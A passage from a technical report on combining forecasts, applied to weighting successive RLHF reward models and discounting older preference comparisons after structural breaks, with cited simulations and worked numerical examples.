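The formula requires the variances and covariances of the errors, which a forecaster has to estimate from a limited record. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes the puzzle to the resulting errors in the weights. Claeskens and colleagues calculate how much these errors increase the variance of the combined error. If the estimated weight is right on average and independent of the forecasts, the increase is q times the variance of that weight. With equal weights, the increase is q(½ − w*)². Estimating the weight therefore gives a lower error variance only if the standard deviation of the estimated weight is smaller than the distance between the best weight and one half. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, that distance is 0.18.

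Claeskens and colleagues also simulated series in which each value depended on the previous two. They combined two forecasts, one using the last value and the other using the value before it, and estimated the weights from 30 observations. They repeated this a million times for each version of the series. The table shows the error variance in three versions.

| Average Bates–Granger weight on the first forecast | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring the correlation | Estimated Bates–Granger weights |
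|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.34 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 0.19 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

Estimating the full weights made the forecast worse in the first two versions, even though the weights in the second were fairly unequal. It helped only in the third, where it reduced the variance by about 15%. Weights that ignored the correlation did almost as well there and did almost no harm in the other two. Smith and Wallis likewise advise forecasters to leave covariances out of the estimate. Timmermann (2006), in the handbook chapter *Forecast Combinations*, notes that simple schemes of this kind often beat attempts to estimate the optimal weights.

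Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights improve little on equal weights, so Elliott and Liao measured the possible gain. In the survey data, the forecasters' errors had similar variances, and every pair was positively correlated. Elliott and Liao assumed equal variances, drew random correlation matrices with no negative correlations, and kept those whose best weights were also non-negative. In the vast majority of these, the best weights improved on equal weights by less than 5%. Under favourable conditions, estimating k weights that add up to one from T observations raises the error variance by a fraction of about (k − 1)/T, which is 6% for seven forecasts and 100 observations. That increase exceeds the gain in nearly every draw. With 200 observations, the increase still exceeded the gain in 90% of draws.

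Equal weights can be exactly optimal even for forecasts that are not interchangeable. The condition is that every row of C has the same sum, meaning each error has the same total covariance with the errors in the whole set.

When Elliott and Liao allowed the best weights to be negative, the possible gains over equal weights grew, and estimated weights often outperformed them with 100 observations. Their explanation of the puzzle therefore depends on what the forecasts are like.

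Some studies may also have been too small to detect a difference. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the best weight on one of two forecasts was 0.25. With fewer than 1,000 observations, a standard test detected the advantage of estimated weights over equal weights less than half the time. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights should do better than equal weights, on average, from about 23 observations of the errors. But with normally distributed errors, it takes about 250 observations to have an even chance of showing at the usual 5% level that even the exact best weights beat equal ones. A finding of "no significant difference" from a few hundred observations is therefore weak evidence that equal weights are just as good.

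Frazier and colleagues trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards. They recommend fitting both together where possible. A developer who keeps R₁ to R₃ unchanged can't do this.

### Where equal weights lose

Equal weights do badly when one of the forecasts is much worse than the others. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two forecasts. One uses the true relationship between an outcome and a predictor, while the other ignores the predictor and always forecasts the past average. The best combination gives the second forecast no weight. If the predictor explains half of the variance in the outcome, the equal-weight average has an error variance 25% higher than the first forecast alone, and a longer record doesn't reduce this gap.

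In such a case, a forecaster can at best match the most accurate forecast. Qian and colleagues call this "combining for adaptation", as opposed to "combining for improvement", where a combination can beat every individual forecast. With adaptation, the forecast error added by estimation grows with the logarithm of the number of forecasts. With estimation of the best weights, it grows almost in proportion to that number when the record is long. If one forecast is already as good as any combination, estimating the best weights therefore adds more error without any benefit.

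Qian and colleagues also suspect that published comparisons make equal weights look better than they are. Researchers usually remove poor forecasting methods before combining the rest, and professional forecasters presumably check their own models before answering a survey. The remaining forecasts are about equally good, so equal weights are a good choice for them. Nobody has screened R₁ to R₄ in this way, and R₁ is in the set because the developer trained it first.

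Near-duplicate forecasts make equal weights perform worse, even if every forecast is equally accurate. Elliott and Liao found that, under their restrictions, equal weights perform worst when one group of forecasts has independent errors and the rest are near-copies of each other. The best weights average the first group and drop the copies, but equal weights count the copies' common error several times. Reward models trained on pooled data may behave like this, since R₃ and R₄ share most of their training data.

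The other exception is ample data, because the error from estimating the weights shrinks towards zero as the record grows, while the loss from using the wrong fixed weights stays the same. More data can also widen the gap in accuracy between the forecasts. *Forecasting with panel data* (2024) considers combining a forecast fitted to one unit's own history, such as one country's, with a forecast fitted to all units together. Combining works best when the two have similar accuracy and weakly correlated errors. With a very long history, the unit's own forecast becomes so much more accurate than the other that there is less reason to combine them.

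### Shrinking towards equal weights

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between equal and estimated weights. Shrinkage takes a point between them:

wᵢ = (1 − α)ŵᵢ + α/k,

where ŵᵢ is the estimated weight and α runs from 0 (estimated weights) to 1 (equal weights). For two models, let v be the variance of the estimated weight and d the distance between the best weight and one half. If the estimate is right on average, the expected loss is

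q[(1 − α)²v + α²d²].

The loss is smallest when α = v/(v + d²), so the best amount of shrinkage rises with the noise in the estimate and falls as the best weight moves away from one half. If v and d² are equal, estimated and equal weights do equally well, and averaging them halves the loss. In practice the forecaster doesn't know d, so the benefit is smaller.

Elliott and Liao compared shrinkage with several other methods in simulations with 100 observations. They also tried subset averaging, which takes the simple average of every subset of at least three forecasts and keeps the average with the lowest past error. The table gives the mean squared error with five forecasts. In the first column, the correlations are random. In the second, two forecasts have independent errors and the other three are near-copies of each other. An unpredictable shock to the outcome contributes 1 to every mean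 squared error in the table.

| Method | Random correlations | Three near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.487 | 1.655 |
| Estimated weights | 1.525 | 1.563 |
| Shrinkage towards equal weights | 1.486 | 1.642 |
| Subset averaging | 1.513 | 1.522 |

Shrinkage avoided the error that comes from estimating weights when equal weights were nearly right, but corrected little when equal weights were wrong. Subset averaging had the opposite strength and weakness. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that Diebold and Shin (2019) combine the two methods by first giving some forecasts a weight of zero and then shrinking the remaining weights towards equality.

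### Estimating weights for reward models

For reward models, held-out comparisons of the newest policy's responses can take the place of past errors. Let Δᵢ be the difference between model i's scores for the two responses in a comparison. The developer fits multipliers a₁ to aₖ so that

1 / (1 + exp(−[a₁Δ₁ + … + aₖΔₖ]))

best predicts which response the judges preferred. This is the calibration method from the previous section, applied to all the models at once. Dividing each multiplier by their sum gives the combination weights. The unknown constant in each model's scores cancels out in Δᵢ. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the true reward, the weights will approach the Bates–Granger weights as the number of comparisons grows.

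One comparison gives much less information than one observed error. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, estimated weights beat equal weights on average after 23 observed errors. Reaching that point takes roughly 300 comparisons if the responses' true rewards have a standard deviation of one point. But a developer who collects tens of thousands of comparisons in each round can set aside a few thousand to estimate the weights, and there are only a few weights. In economics, the main argument for equal weights is that the record is short, so that argument is much weaker here.

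All the held-out comparisons in a round come from one policy. The developer can use them to estimate very precisely how to weight the models on that policy's responses, but they provide little evidence of how well the same weights will work after optimisation has changed the policy. To check that, the developer has to fit weights in one round and test them on comparisons from the next. Weights first become necessary when R₂ exists, so by the time R₄ is ready, there have been only two such tests, on the third and fourth batches. Economists also have few observations, but Elliott and Liao had more than 40 quarters for each group.

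Simulation could provide more tests. *The Simulacrum* (2026) applies it to the forecasting puzzle by generating artificial series as mixtures of two standard models, with weights drawn at random, and training a neural network to recover the weights. A developer could similarly simulate many sequences of rounds with a gold reward model and learn which weights work best on the next policy. The result would depend on how closely the simulated judges and policies resembled the real ones.

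### Why the newest model is usually not an equal

The survey forecasters whom Elliott and Liao studied had similar error variances. The variances of successive reward models probably differ more, at least on the current policy's responses, which are most like the newest model's training data. If the developer pools the data, the newest model was also trained on more comparisons than the earlier ones. It can still be worse if its batch was small, its judges were careless or its training data no longer included examples of an old fault.

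Unequal accuracy does more harm when the models' errors are highly correlated. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that share a pretrained network tend to make some of the same mistakes. The table shows how much larger an older model's error standard deviation can be than the newer model's before it reaches each of two limits.

| Correlation of the errors | Equal weights no longer beat the newer model alone | Best weight on the older model reaches zero |
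|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% larger | never |
| 0.5 | 30% larger | 100% larger |
| 0.9 | 5% larger | 11% larger |

With a correlation of 0.9, an older model must be almost as accurate as the newer one to justify an equal weight. Between the two limits, a small positive weight is better than take-last or equal weights.

The derivation's assumption that the errors of old reward models average zero may not hold either. If R₁ overrates long answers and the policy now writes answers of very different lengths, R₁'s error varies with the response and doesn't cancel out as a constant would. Fitting the multipliers to recent comparisons will then reduce R₁'s weight, while equal weights will keep the full bias.

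A simple way to check whether equal weights help is to use the models' predicted probabilities instead of their scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a response wins and the result, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) shows that several results about averaging under squared error also hold for this score and others like it, including that a combined forecast beats the average score of its members by exactly the amount of their disagreement. Suppose the newer model has a Brier score of 0.20 and the older one 0.24, where lower is better. The average of these scores is 0.22, so disagreement has to lower the score by more than 0.02 for the equal-weight average to beat the newer model. This requires the two predicted probabilities to differ by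 about 28 percentage points, measured as a root mean square. If they usually differ by only 10 points, averaging them equally will give worse predictions than using the newer model alone.

Shrinkage also suits reward models, but the target doesn't have to be equal weights. A developer can shrink towards take-last by using a target of 1 for the newest model and 0 for the others. In the two-model example, the best weight on the newer model is closer to one half than to 1 when the correlation is 0.5, and closer to 1 when it is 0.9. Weights that decline with a model's age are a target between equal weights and take-last. Subset averaging also takes little compute with so few models. Four reward models have only 15 subsets, so the developer can test all of them on the same held-out comparisons.

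Negative weights are riskier for reward models than for forecasts. If R₁ has a negative weight, the policy earns reward for responses that R₁ scores low. This may correct a shared error on the held-out comparisons, but it also rewards inventing references if R₁ gives invented references low scores and the newer models have never seen any. Requiring weights of zero or above removes this incentive. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues cite forecasting studies in which this restriction did at least as well as the simple average and better than other regression weights.

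This section applies forecasting results to reward models by analogy. A later section describes a 2026 comparison that tested weighting rules directly on reward models.

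## Structural breaks and how much to trust older rounds

R₁ may predict the newest comparisons badly because the policy now writes different responses, because the judges have changed or received new instructions, or because people's preferences have changed. Each cause calls for different treatment of the old comparisons.

### Three kinds of change

When optimisation changes the policy, judges see different pairs of responses, but the probability that a judge would prefer one given response to another stays the same. If judges in round 1 preferred an honest "I don't know" to an invented reference, they would still prefer it in round 4. The old labels remain correct, though they concern responses the policy may no longer write.

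A change of judges or instructions affects the labels. Suppose that the developer gives no guidance on length for three rounds and then tells judges to prefer short answers. Under the new instructions, judges would reverse many of the old labels on the same pairs. A change like this is usually sudden, and the developer knows when it happened.

Preferences can also change while the instructions stay the same. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) lists new information, demographic change and social influence among the causes. Such a change can be sudden or gradual, and nobody records when it happened.

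New instructions and new preferences are structural breaks because they change the relation that the reward model has to learn. A new policy only changes which responses the developer has data on. Discounting comparisons by age helps after a structural break, but when only the policy has changed, it makes more sense to weight old comparisons by their relevance to the policy's current outputs. The next section covers this weighting.

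### When old data help despite a break

Take an invented example in which a developer wants to estimate how strongly judges now prefer short answers. Each round gives an estimate with an error variance of 1. A break came just before round 4, and in the first three rounds the true value differed from today's by d. Round 4 alone gives an unbiased estimate with a mean squared error of 1. Pooling all four rounds cuts the variance to 1/4, but three quarters of the data are off by d, so the estimate has a bias of ¾d. Its mean squared error is

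1/4 + (9/16)d².

This is less than 1 when d is below about 1.15, so pooling is better even when the shift is slightly larger than the standard deviation of one round's error.

That standard deviation depends on the amount of relevant data. Suppose the developer measures how often judges choose the shorter of two answers. With 10,000 comparisons per round, the standard error is about half a percentage point, and pooling stops helping once the true share has moved by 0.6 points. With 100 relevant comparisons per round, pooling helps until the share has moved by about 6 points. A developer could therefore sensibly ignore old evidence about length, which nearly every comparison provides, but keep old evidence about a rare kind of medical question.

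### Windows and discounts

A rolling window gives equal weight to the newest few rounds and drops the rest. Exponential discounting keeps every round but multiplies its weight by a factor γ for each round of age. With γ at ½, four rounds count in the ratio 1 : ½ : ¼ : ⅛. If all four are equally informative and nothing has changed, the information left is that of

(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛)² / (1 + ¼ + 1/16 + 1/64) ≈ 2.6 rounds.

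As rounds accumulate, this figure approaches (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 3 when γ is ½. So if a developer halves the weight with each older round, the estimate will never be more precise than one from three fully weighted rounds, however many rounds there are.

In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick avoid choosing a single window by making a forecast from each of several, all ending at the present, and averaging the forecasts equally. The newest observations are in every window and the oldest only in the longest, so older observations get less weight. Windows of one, two, three and four rounds give weights of 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%, from newest round to oldest, almost the same as halving the weight with each older round.

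The table gives the mean squared error of each method in the invented example.

| Method | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest round only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newest two rounds | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| All four rounds equally | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| Weights halved each round | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Average over four windows | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.29 |
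| Best weights if d is known | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

Halving and averaging over windows come close to the best result for moderate shifts. They lose some performance when nothing has changed, and they still use too much old data after a large break.

Pesaran and Pick's own calculations show a similar pattern. They considered a series of 100 observations whose mean shifted once, ten observations before the end, by one standard deviation of the noise. Forecasting the next observation from the whole series gave a mean squared error of 1.82, of which 1 came from the unpredictable noise in that observation. Averaging over windows reduced the error to 1.51. Without any shift, averaging raised the error by less than 0.01. In their simulations, estimating the date of the break and discarding everything before it did worse than averaging for shifts of up to three quarters of a standard deviation,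 but better for a shift of one standard deviation.

They then forecast weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices. Averaging over windows gave a root mean squared error of 61.48, against 63.55 for discarding the data before the last estimated break and 61.60 for using all the data. Its improvement was statistically significant for eight indices when compared with discarding, and for none when compared with using all the data. Stock returns are mostly noise, so these results are better evidence against discarding older data than for any particular way of discounting it.

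Structural breaks are a common reason for forecasters to combine models, according to a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, because models that adapt at different speeds can compensate for each other. A developer could similarly average a reward model trained on the newest batch with one trained on all batches.

### When the date of the break is uncertain

In *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013) derived the weights that minimise the mean squared error for two kinds of change. If the true value drifts a little in every period, exponential discounting is close to optimal in a long series. The best γ is the one for which (1 − γ)/√γ equals the ratio of the drift's standard deviation per period to that of the noise. Halving the weight each round (γ = 0.5) is right if preferences typically move by about 0.7 of one round's standard error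 between rounds. In an earlier version (2011), they pointed out that the usual discount factors imply very slow drift. A γ of 0.95 corresponds to a ratio of only 0.05.

After a single sudden break, the best weights are the same for all observations on the same side of it, however old they are. In the invented example, each of the three rounds before the break gets a weight of 1/(4 + 3d²), which is 14% when d is 1, and the newest round gets the remaining 57%.

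If the date of the break is unknown, the forecaster can treat every date as equally likely and average the best weights over all of them. For a long series of T observations, this gives observation t a "robust" weight proportional to −log(1 − t/T). The formula doesn't depend on the size of the break, because uncertainty about the size affects the weights much less than uncertainty about the date. A developer who has changed the instructions already knows the date, which is the more useful of the two. The approximation is poor for very short series. With four rounds it gives rounds 3 and 4 equal weight, so it is better suited to dated weekly batches.

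Pesaran and colleagues tested these weights on simulated series of 100 observations with a break five observations from the end. The table shows the mean squared error as a fraction of the error under equal weights. Shift sizes are in standard deviations of the noise.

| Method | Shift 0.5 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights, break known | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Best weights, break estimated | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
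| Only data after the estimated break | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Robust weights, break known to be recent | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Robust weights, break at any date | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Average over windows | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Exponential discounting, estimated γ | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

Estimating a small break did more harm than ignoring it, much as estimated combination weights can do worse than equal ones. A large break was easy to find, and weights based on the estimated break then beat the robust weights. Even rough knowledge of the date helped a great deal. The forecaster in the fourth row knew only that the break was in the last quarter of the series, excluding the final 2%.

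Pesaran and colleagues forecast GDP growth in nine countries from the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Averaged across countries, robust weights cut the mean squared error by 8.5% one quarter ahead, but by less than 1% four quarters ahead. Using only the data after the last estimated break raised the error by 19% one quarter ahead and 7% four quarters ahead. For 2001–2006, however, four-quarter forecasts with robust weights were 10% worse than those with equal weights.

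In the same study, when the researchers chose a separate discount rate for each country from its last 40 early observations, the one-quarter error was more than four times that of equal weights. When they used the average of the nine rates, the error was 8% lower than with equal weights. A developer who tunes a separate discount for each topic may have the same problem where data are scarce.

Two of the paper's other results show that older data should sometimes get more weight than newer data. If only the noise changes, noisier observations should get less weight, so developers should rely more on older rounds if a new group of judges is careless. After two breaks in opposite directions, the oldest data can get the largest weights. In one example, the true value was 0.5 standard deviations below its present level for 30 observations, 1.5 above it for the next 30, and at its present level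 for the last 40. The best weights give each of the oldest observations about 1.2 times the weight of each of the newest, because the old biases offset each other. Instructions that were first too permissive and then too strict could produce such a pattern, but a developer would need to know the size of both shifts to choose the weights.

### Discounting preference data

Son and colleagues apply exponential discounting to comparisons. If T is the present and a comparison dates from t, its contribution to the loss is

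−γ^(T − t − 1) log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the response the judge preferred and y⁻ the other one. With γ at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Their method, NS-DPO, uses the discounted loss in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The score R is then the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the reference policy's, times a constant. The same discount works for an ordinary reward model.

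Son and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies whose scores are linear in p fixed features. They assume that every date has some comparisons, that the reference policy's responses vary along every feature, and that the true preference parameters move by a total of at most B, which the developer knows. With γ = 1 − √(B/(pT)), the learned policy's shortfall in true reward is then at most of order

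p B^(1/2) n^(−1/4),

apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas standard results without drift require only four times as many. The bound also shrinks only if B grows more slowly than the square root of n. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to n and the bound rises, so it guarantees nothing.

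The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and simulated drift over 100 dates. In one set, the labels came from one reward model before a sudden change and from another afterwards. The researchers varied the date of the change and the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed. When the change was recent and the reward models disagreed on nearly all comparisons, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. When they disagreed on 70% or fewer, the two methods did about equally well. In another experiment, survey answers moved gradually from American opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt, so that the model could learn what had changed, made little difference.

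NS-DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift, but the test set was too small to reveal a small loss in accuracy. It had 500 comparisons, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points. Some loss is plausible because discounting with γ at 0.95 leaves about as much information as 39 of the 100 dates would provide.

In a smaller simulation with 20 comparisons per date, a sliding window did as well as discounting if it covered only the dates since preferences had settled. Longer windows included conflicting labels and did worse. Discounting was less sensitive to its parameter γ, with accuracy above 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97.

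Two features of these tests limit what they show about training in rounds. In the tests where preferences shifted from helpfulness to safety, the researchers used the known date of the shift to set γ, so that comparisons from before the shift had less than 1% of the weight of the newest ones. NS-DPO therefore came close to discarding old data at exactly the right date. The researchers also assigned dates to comparisons at random or reused the same questions at every date, so old and new comparisons involved the same kinds of responses. In real rounds the policy changes too, and discounting old comparisons can weaken the only evidence about faults the policy no longer shows.

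### Drift that affects only some users

Discounting by age treats all old comparisons as equally unreliable. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) argue in *PEARL* that this wastes information when only some preferences have changed. Their system chooses one of four responses for a user and receives the user's rating of only that response. A small reward model predicts the ratings, and the system tracks how certain these predictions are for different features of users and responses. In standard methods of this kind, certainty only grows as data accumulate. PEARL lowers it when a prediction is worse than usual for that user, but only for the features involved. The system is then more likely to try other responses with those features.

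The researchers tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After the initial training, they inverted every rating from some users. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a 0 to 1 scale, after ten passes through the data. The "greedy" version also keeps learning but always chooses the response with the highest predicted rating.

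| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | 0.684 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 |

When half the users' ratings were inverted, the best sliding-window method reached only 0.560, barely above the 0.542 for random choice. This is weak evidence against windows in general, because the longest one held 1,000 interactions, fewer than one per user. PEARL's advantage took time to appear, and the experiment repeated the same interactions ten times, which real users do not do. On the first pass, the greedy version was ahead by 0.013 when a quarter of users had changed, and the two were statistically tied when half had.

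The experiment also doesn't test part of the argument. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate their method with users who change their minds about one thing, such as detail, but not about another, such as accuracy. In the experiment, however, every simulated user whose preferences changed reversed all of them.

PEARL's selective forgetting affects which responses the system tries, but does not change the weights of old comparisons in training. A developer who trains in rounds can still apply the same principle by discounting only the comparisons that a change affects. For example, new instructions about medical questions give no reason to discount old comparisons about computer code. Tracking prediction errors separately for each topic or group of users would show where to collect new labels first.

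### Discounting comparisons or discounting models

A developer can discount old comparisons when training one new reward model, or keep R₁ to R₄ and give the older ones smaller combination weights. The two methods can produce very different results even with the same discount.

Suppose that, in the earlier case where only the first batch contains invented references, judges preferred the honest answer 95% of the time. A new model trained on all four batches, with weights halved for each round of age, can still learn the full 2.9-point gap, because no later comparison reduces it. The discount lowers the weight of the first batch's comparisons in the loss, which matters mainly when other data would shrink the gap or training stops early. If the developer instead averages four models, each trained on its own batch, R₁ gets only 1/15 of the total weight. If the other three give the same score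 with or without invented references, the gap shrinks to 0.2 points.

The two methods give more similar results when old and new labels conflict. Suppose judges preferred the longer answer 90% of the time in the first three rounds and 30% of the time in round 4. If each round gets half the weight of the next, the model trained on the weighted comparisons predicts that 58% of judges will prefer the longer answer, and the weighted average of the four rounds' models predicts 64%. Both favour the longer answer, although judges in round 4 usually preferred the shorter one, so halving is too weak a discount for a break this large and recent.

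Discounting old models can also favour old data over new if the developer trained each model on all the data collected so far. R₄ was then trained on all four batches, R₃ on the first three, and so on. If each model roughly reflects the average of its training data, halving a model's weight in the combination for each round of age gives the newest batch 13% of the total influence and the oldest 36%. The developer can avoid this by discounting the comparisons themselves, but must then retrain on every batch in each round.

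### Testing for a break

Relabelling old pairs is the most direct way to find a break. The developer takes a random sample of pairs from the first batch and asks current judges to compare them under the current instructions. Because the responses are the same, a change in the policy cannot explain any difference between the old and new labels. Judges often disagree even without a break, so the developer also needs to relabel a sample from the newest batch as a baseline. If second judgments agree with the original labels 75% of the time for new pairs and 70% for old ones, the developer needs about 1,250 pairs from each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If agreement on the old pairs is 65%, about 330 pairs from each batch are enough.

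Lower agreement could also mean that the original judges were less careful. The direction of the disagreements helps tell the two explanations apart. If judges once chose the longer answer 60% of the time and now choose it 40% of the time for the same pairs, carelessness alone can't explain the change, because random mistakes pull a share towards 50% but not past it.

To find the cause of the change, the developer can give some current judges the old instructions. If their choices match the old labels, the new instructions explain the change. If they don't, either the judges or their preferences have changed. The developer can find out which by asking some of the original judges to repeat their work under the old instructions.

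Economists have formal tests for breaks at unknown dates. Pesaran and colleagues used one by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, which finds the dates that best divide a series into stable segments and adds a break only if it significantly improves the fit. If a developer applies such a test to an old reward model's errors on each new batch, a detected break could reflect a new policy rather than a change in preferences. The developer can avoid this problem by including the same few hundred pairs in every batch and applying the test to the judges' choices on those pairs.

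If the developer finds a break, relabelling can also repair the data. The old responses are still useful, including those with faults that the policy no longer shows, and only their labels are out of date. Relabelling everything may cost too much, but the sample will show which topics have changed, so the developer can relabel those and keep the other comparisons at full weight.

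## Weights that depend on the response being scored

A fixed weight gives a reward model the same influence on every score, whether or not the model was trained on responses like the one it is scoring. In the earlier examples, R₁ was more accurate about invented references and R₄ about clarifying questions. Any fixed weight large enough for R₁ to penalise invented references also lets it penalise clarifying questions. Weights that vary by response can avoid this if the developer can tell where each model is reliable.

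### Two perfect models with a useless average

*Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2008) gives an example with only two inputs, a and b, whose correct values are 1 and 0. One predictor, trained only on a, outputs 1 everywhere, and another, trained only on b, outputs 0 everywhere. Each is perfect on its own data, but their average is wrong by ½ on both inputs.

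Changing the weights doesn't reduce the average error if a and b are equally common. With weight z on the first predictor, the output is z at both inputs. The error is 1 − z at a and z at b, so the average is ½ for every z, and more data for estimating the weights would not reduce it.

### Weighting by density

Their solution gives each predictor more weight on inputs that are common in its own training data. Let Qᵢ(u) be the probability of input u in source i, and let hᵢ be the predictor for that source. Suppose that the new inputs come from a mixture of the k sources with known shares λᵢ, so that P(u) = λ₁Q₁(u) + … + λₖQₖ(u). The combined prediction is

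h(u) = Σᵢ [λᵢQᵢ(u) / P(u)] hᵢ(u).

The weights add up to one at every input. By Bayes' rule, each weight is the probability that u came from source i. In the example, the first predictor gets all the weight at a and the second gets all the weight at b, so both errors disappear.

If each predictor has an average loss of at most ε on its own source, the combination has an average loss of at most ε on the mixture. The proof requires a convex loss, such as absolute or squared error. With a convex loss, a weighted average of predictions never has a higher loss than the same weighted average of the individual losses. Writing Lᵢ(u) for the loss of predictor i at u, the average loss of h is therefore at most

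Σᵤ P(u) Σᵢ [λᵢQᵢ(u) / P(u)] Lᵢ(u) = Σᵢ λᵢ Σᵤ Qᵢ(u)Lᵢ(u) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢε = ε.

P(u) cancels in the first step, which leaves each predictor's average loss on its own source. A predictor's errors on inputs that never appear in its source therefore do not affect the bound.

If the shares are unknown, a developer can set them all to 1/k, but the guarantee weakens to kε. Mansour and colleagues show that the loss can come close to this bound. With two sources and an ε of 0.1, it can reach 0.19. They also prove that a single choice of shares can keep the loss within any small margin of ε on every mixture, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find it. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) provides an algorithm that learns the shares from examples of each source, in one case within seconds on a single processor.

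Mansour and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They trained one predictor of star ratings for each category and tested the combinations on an equal mixture of all four. They estimated the densities with language models based on single-word frequencies. Even with these rough estimates, the density-weighted rule clearly beat a fixed average.

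### Using the policies' likelihoods

Reward models trained in rounds have an advantage here, because a known policy wrote the responses in each batch. The policy πᵢ₋₁ wrote the responses from which Rᵢ learned, and the developer can compute its probability for any text. The weight of Rᵢ on response y to prompt x becomes

wᵢ(x, y) = λᵢπᵢ₋₁(y | x) / [λ₁π₀(y | x) + … + λₖπₖ₋₁(y | x)].

This formula assumes that each reward model learned only from its own batch and that every round used the same mix of prompts. For a model trained on pooled data, the developer would average the response's likelihood under all the policies that contributed data. With four rounds, scoring a response means running four old policies as well as four reward models. The guarantee also assumes that the correct scores haven't changed, so it covers changes in the policy but not in the judges, instructions or preferences.

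When the weights vary between responses, the unknown constant in each reward model's scores can affect the ranking, which it can't do in a fixed average. Suppose R₁ and R₄ both rate two responses as equally good, but all of R₄'s scores are 10 points higher. If R₄ has a weight of 0.2 on one response and 0.8 on the other, their combined scores differ by 6 points. The developer can avoid this by standardising the scores first, or by using one set of weights for each pair and averaging the models' score differences, so that the constants cancel. The pairwise method can produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so it suits DPO better than methods that need a score for each response.

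### Long texts and unfamiliar responses

The likelihood of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so small differences multiply. If π₃ gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than π₀ does, the whole response is about 17,000 times as likely under π₃, and R₄ gets nearly all the weight.

That may be the wrong choice. Suppose the answer also contains an invented reference, which π₃ is 1,000 times less likely to write than π₀. The whole answer is still 17 times as likely under π₃. If R₁ and R₄ are the only models and have equal shares, R₄ gets about 95% of the weight, even though only R₁ has learned that invented references are bad. The likelihoods measure how closely the whole answer resembles each round's responses, but the developer needs to know which model has learned about the fault.

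An optimised policy can also write responses that were rare in every earlier round. The weights give no warning of this, because they add up to one however unlikely the response was under all the old policies. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, extend the guarantee to new inputs that don't come from a mixture of the sources. One version bounds the average loss by

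√(dεM),

where M is the largest possible loss and d measures the distance from the sources. To calculate d, take the ratio of each input's new probability to its probability under the closest mixture, and average this ratio over the new inputs. If losses range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound reaches 1 when d is 100, and then guarantees nothing. Policy optimisation can easily go that far: in the first section's example, a one-point error made a response about 22,000 times as likely as an equally good one.

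The bound is also nearly tight. Mansour and colleagues show this by constructing a new distribution that raises the probability of exactly the inputs that the predictor gets wrong. Policy optimisation similarly raises the probability of overrated responses, as the next section explains.

A developer can soften the weights by using each policy's average log-probability per token instead of the likelihood of the whole text. This stops one model from taking nearly all the weight, but the original guarantee no longer applies. A developer can also train a classifier to predict which source an input came from and use its probabilities as the weights. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) found that this worked better than estimating densities. The classifier would also work for comparisons of responses from unknown policies, such as the open-source data used for LLaMA 2. But if it identifies the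 round almost perfectly, its weights will be just as extreme as those from the likelihoods.

### Weighting old comparisons towards the current policy

Likelihoods can also determine how much each comparison counts when the developer trains a single reward model. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on a comparison by the probability that the current policy would write that pair, divided by the probability under the policy that did write it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the weight

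v = [π_new(y⁺ | x) π_new(y⁻ | x)] / [π_old(y⁺ | x) π_old(y⁻ | x)],

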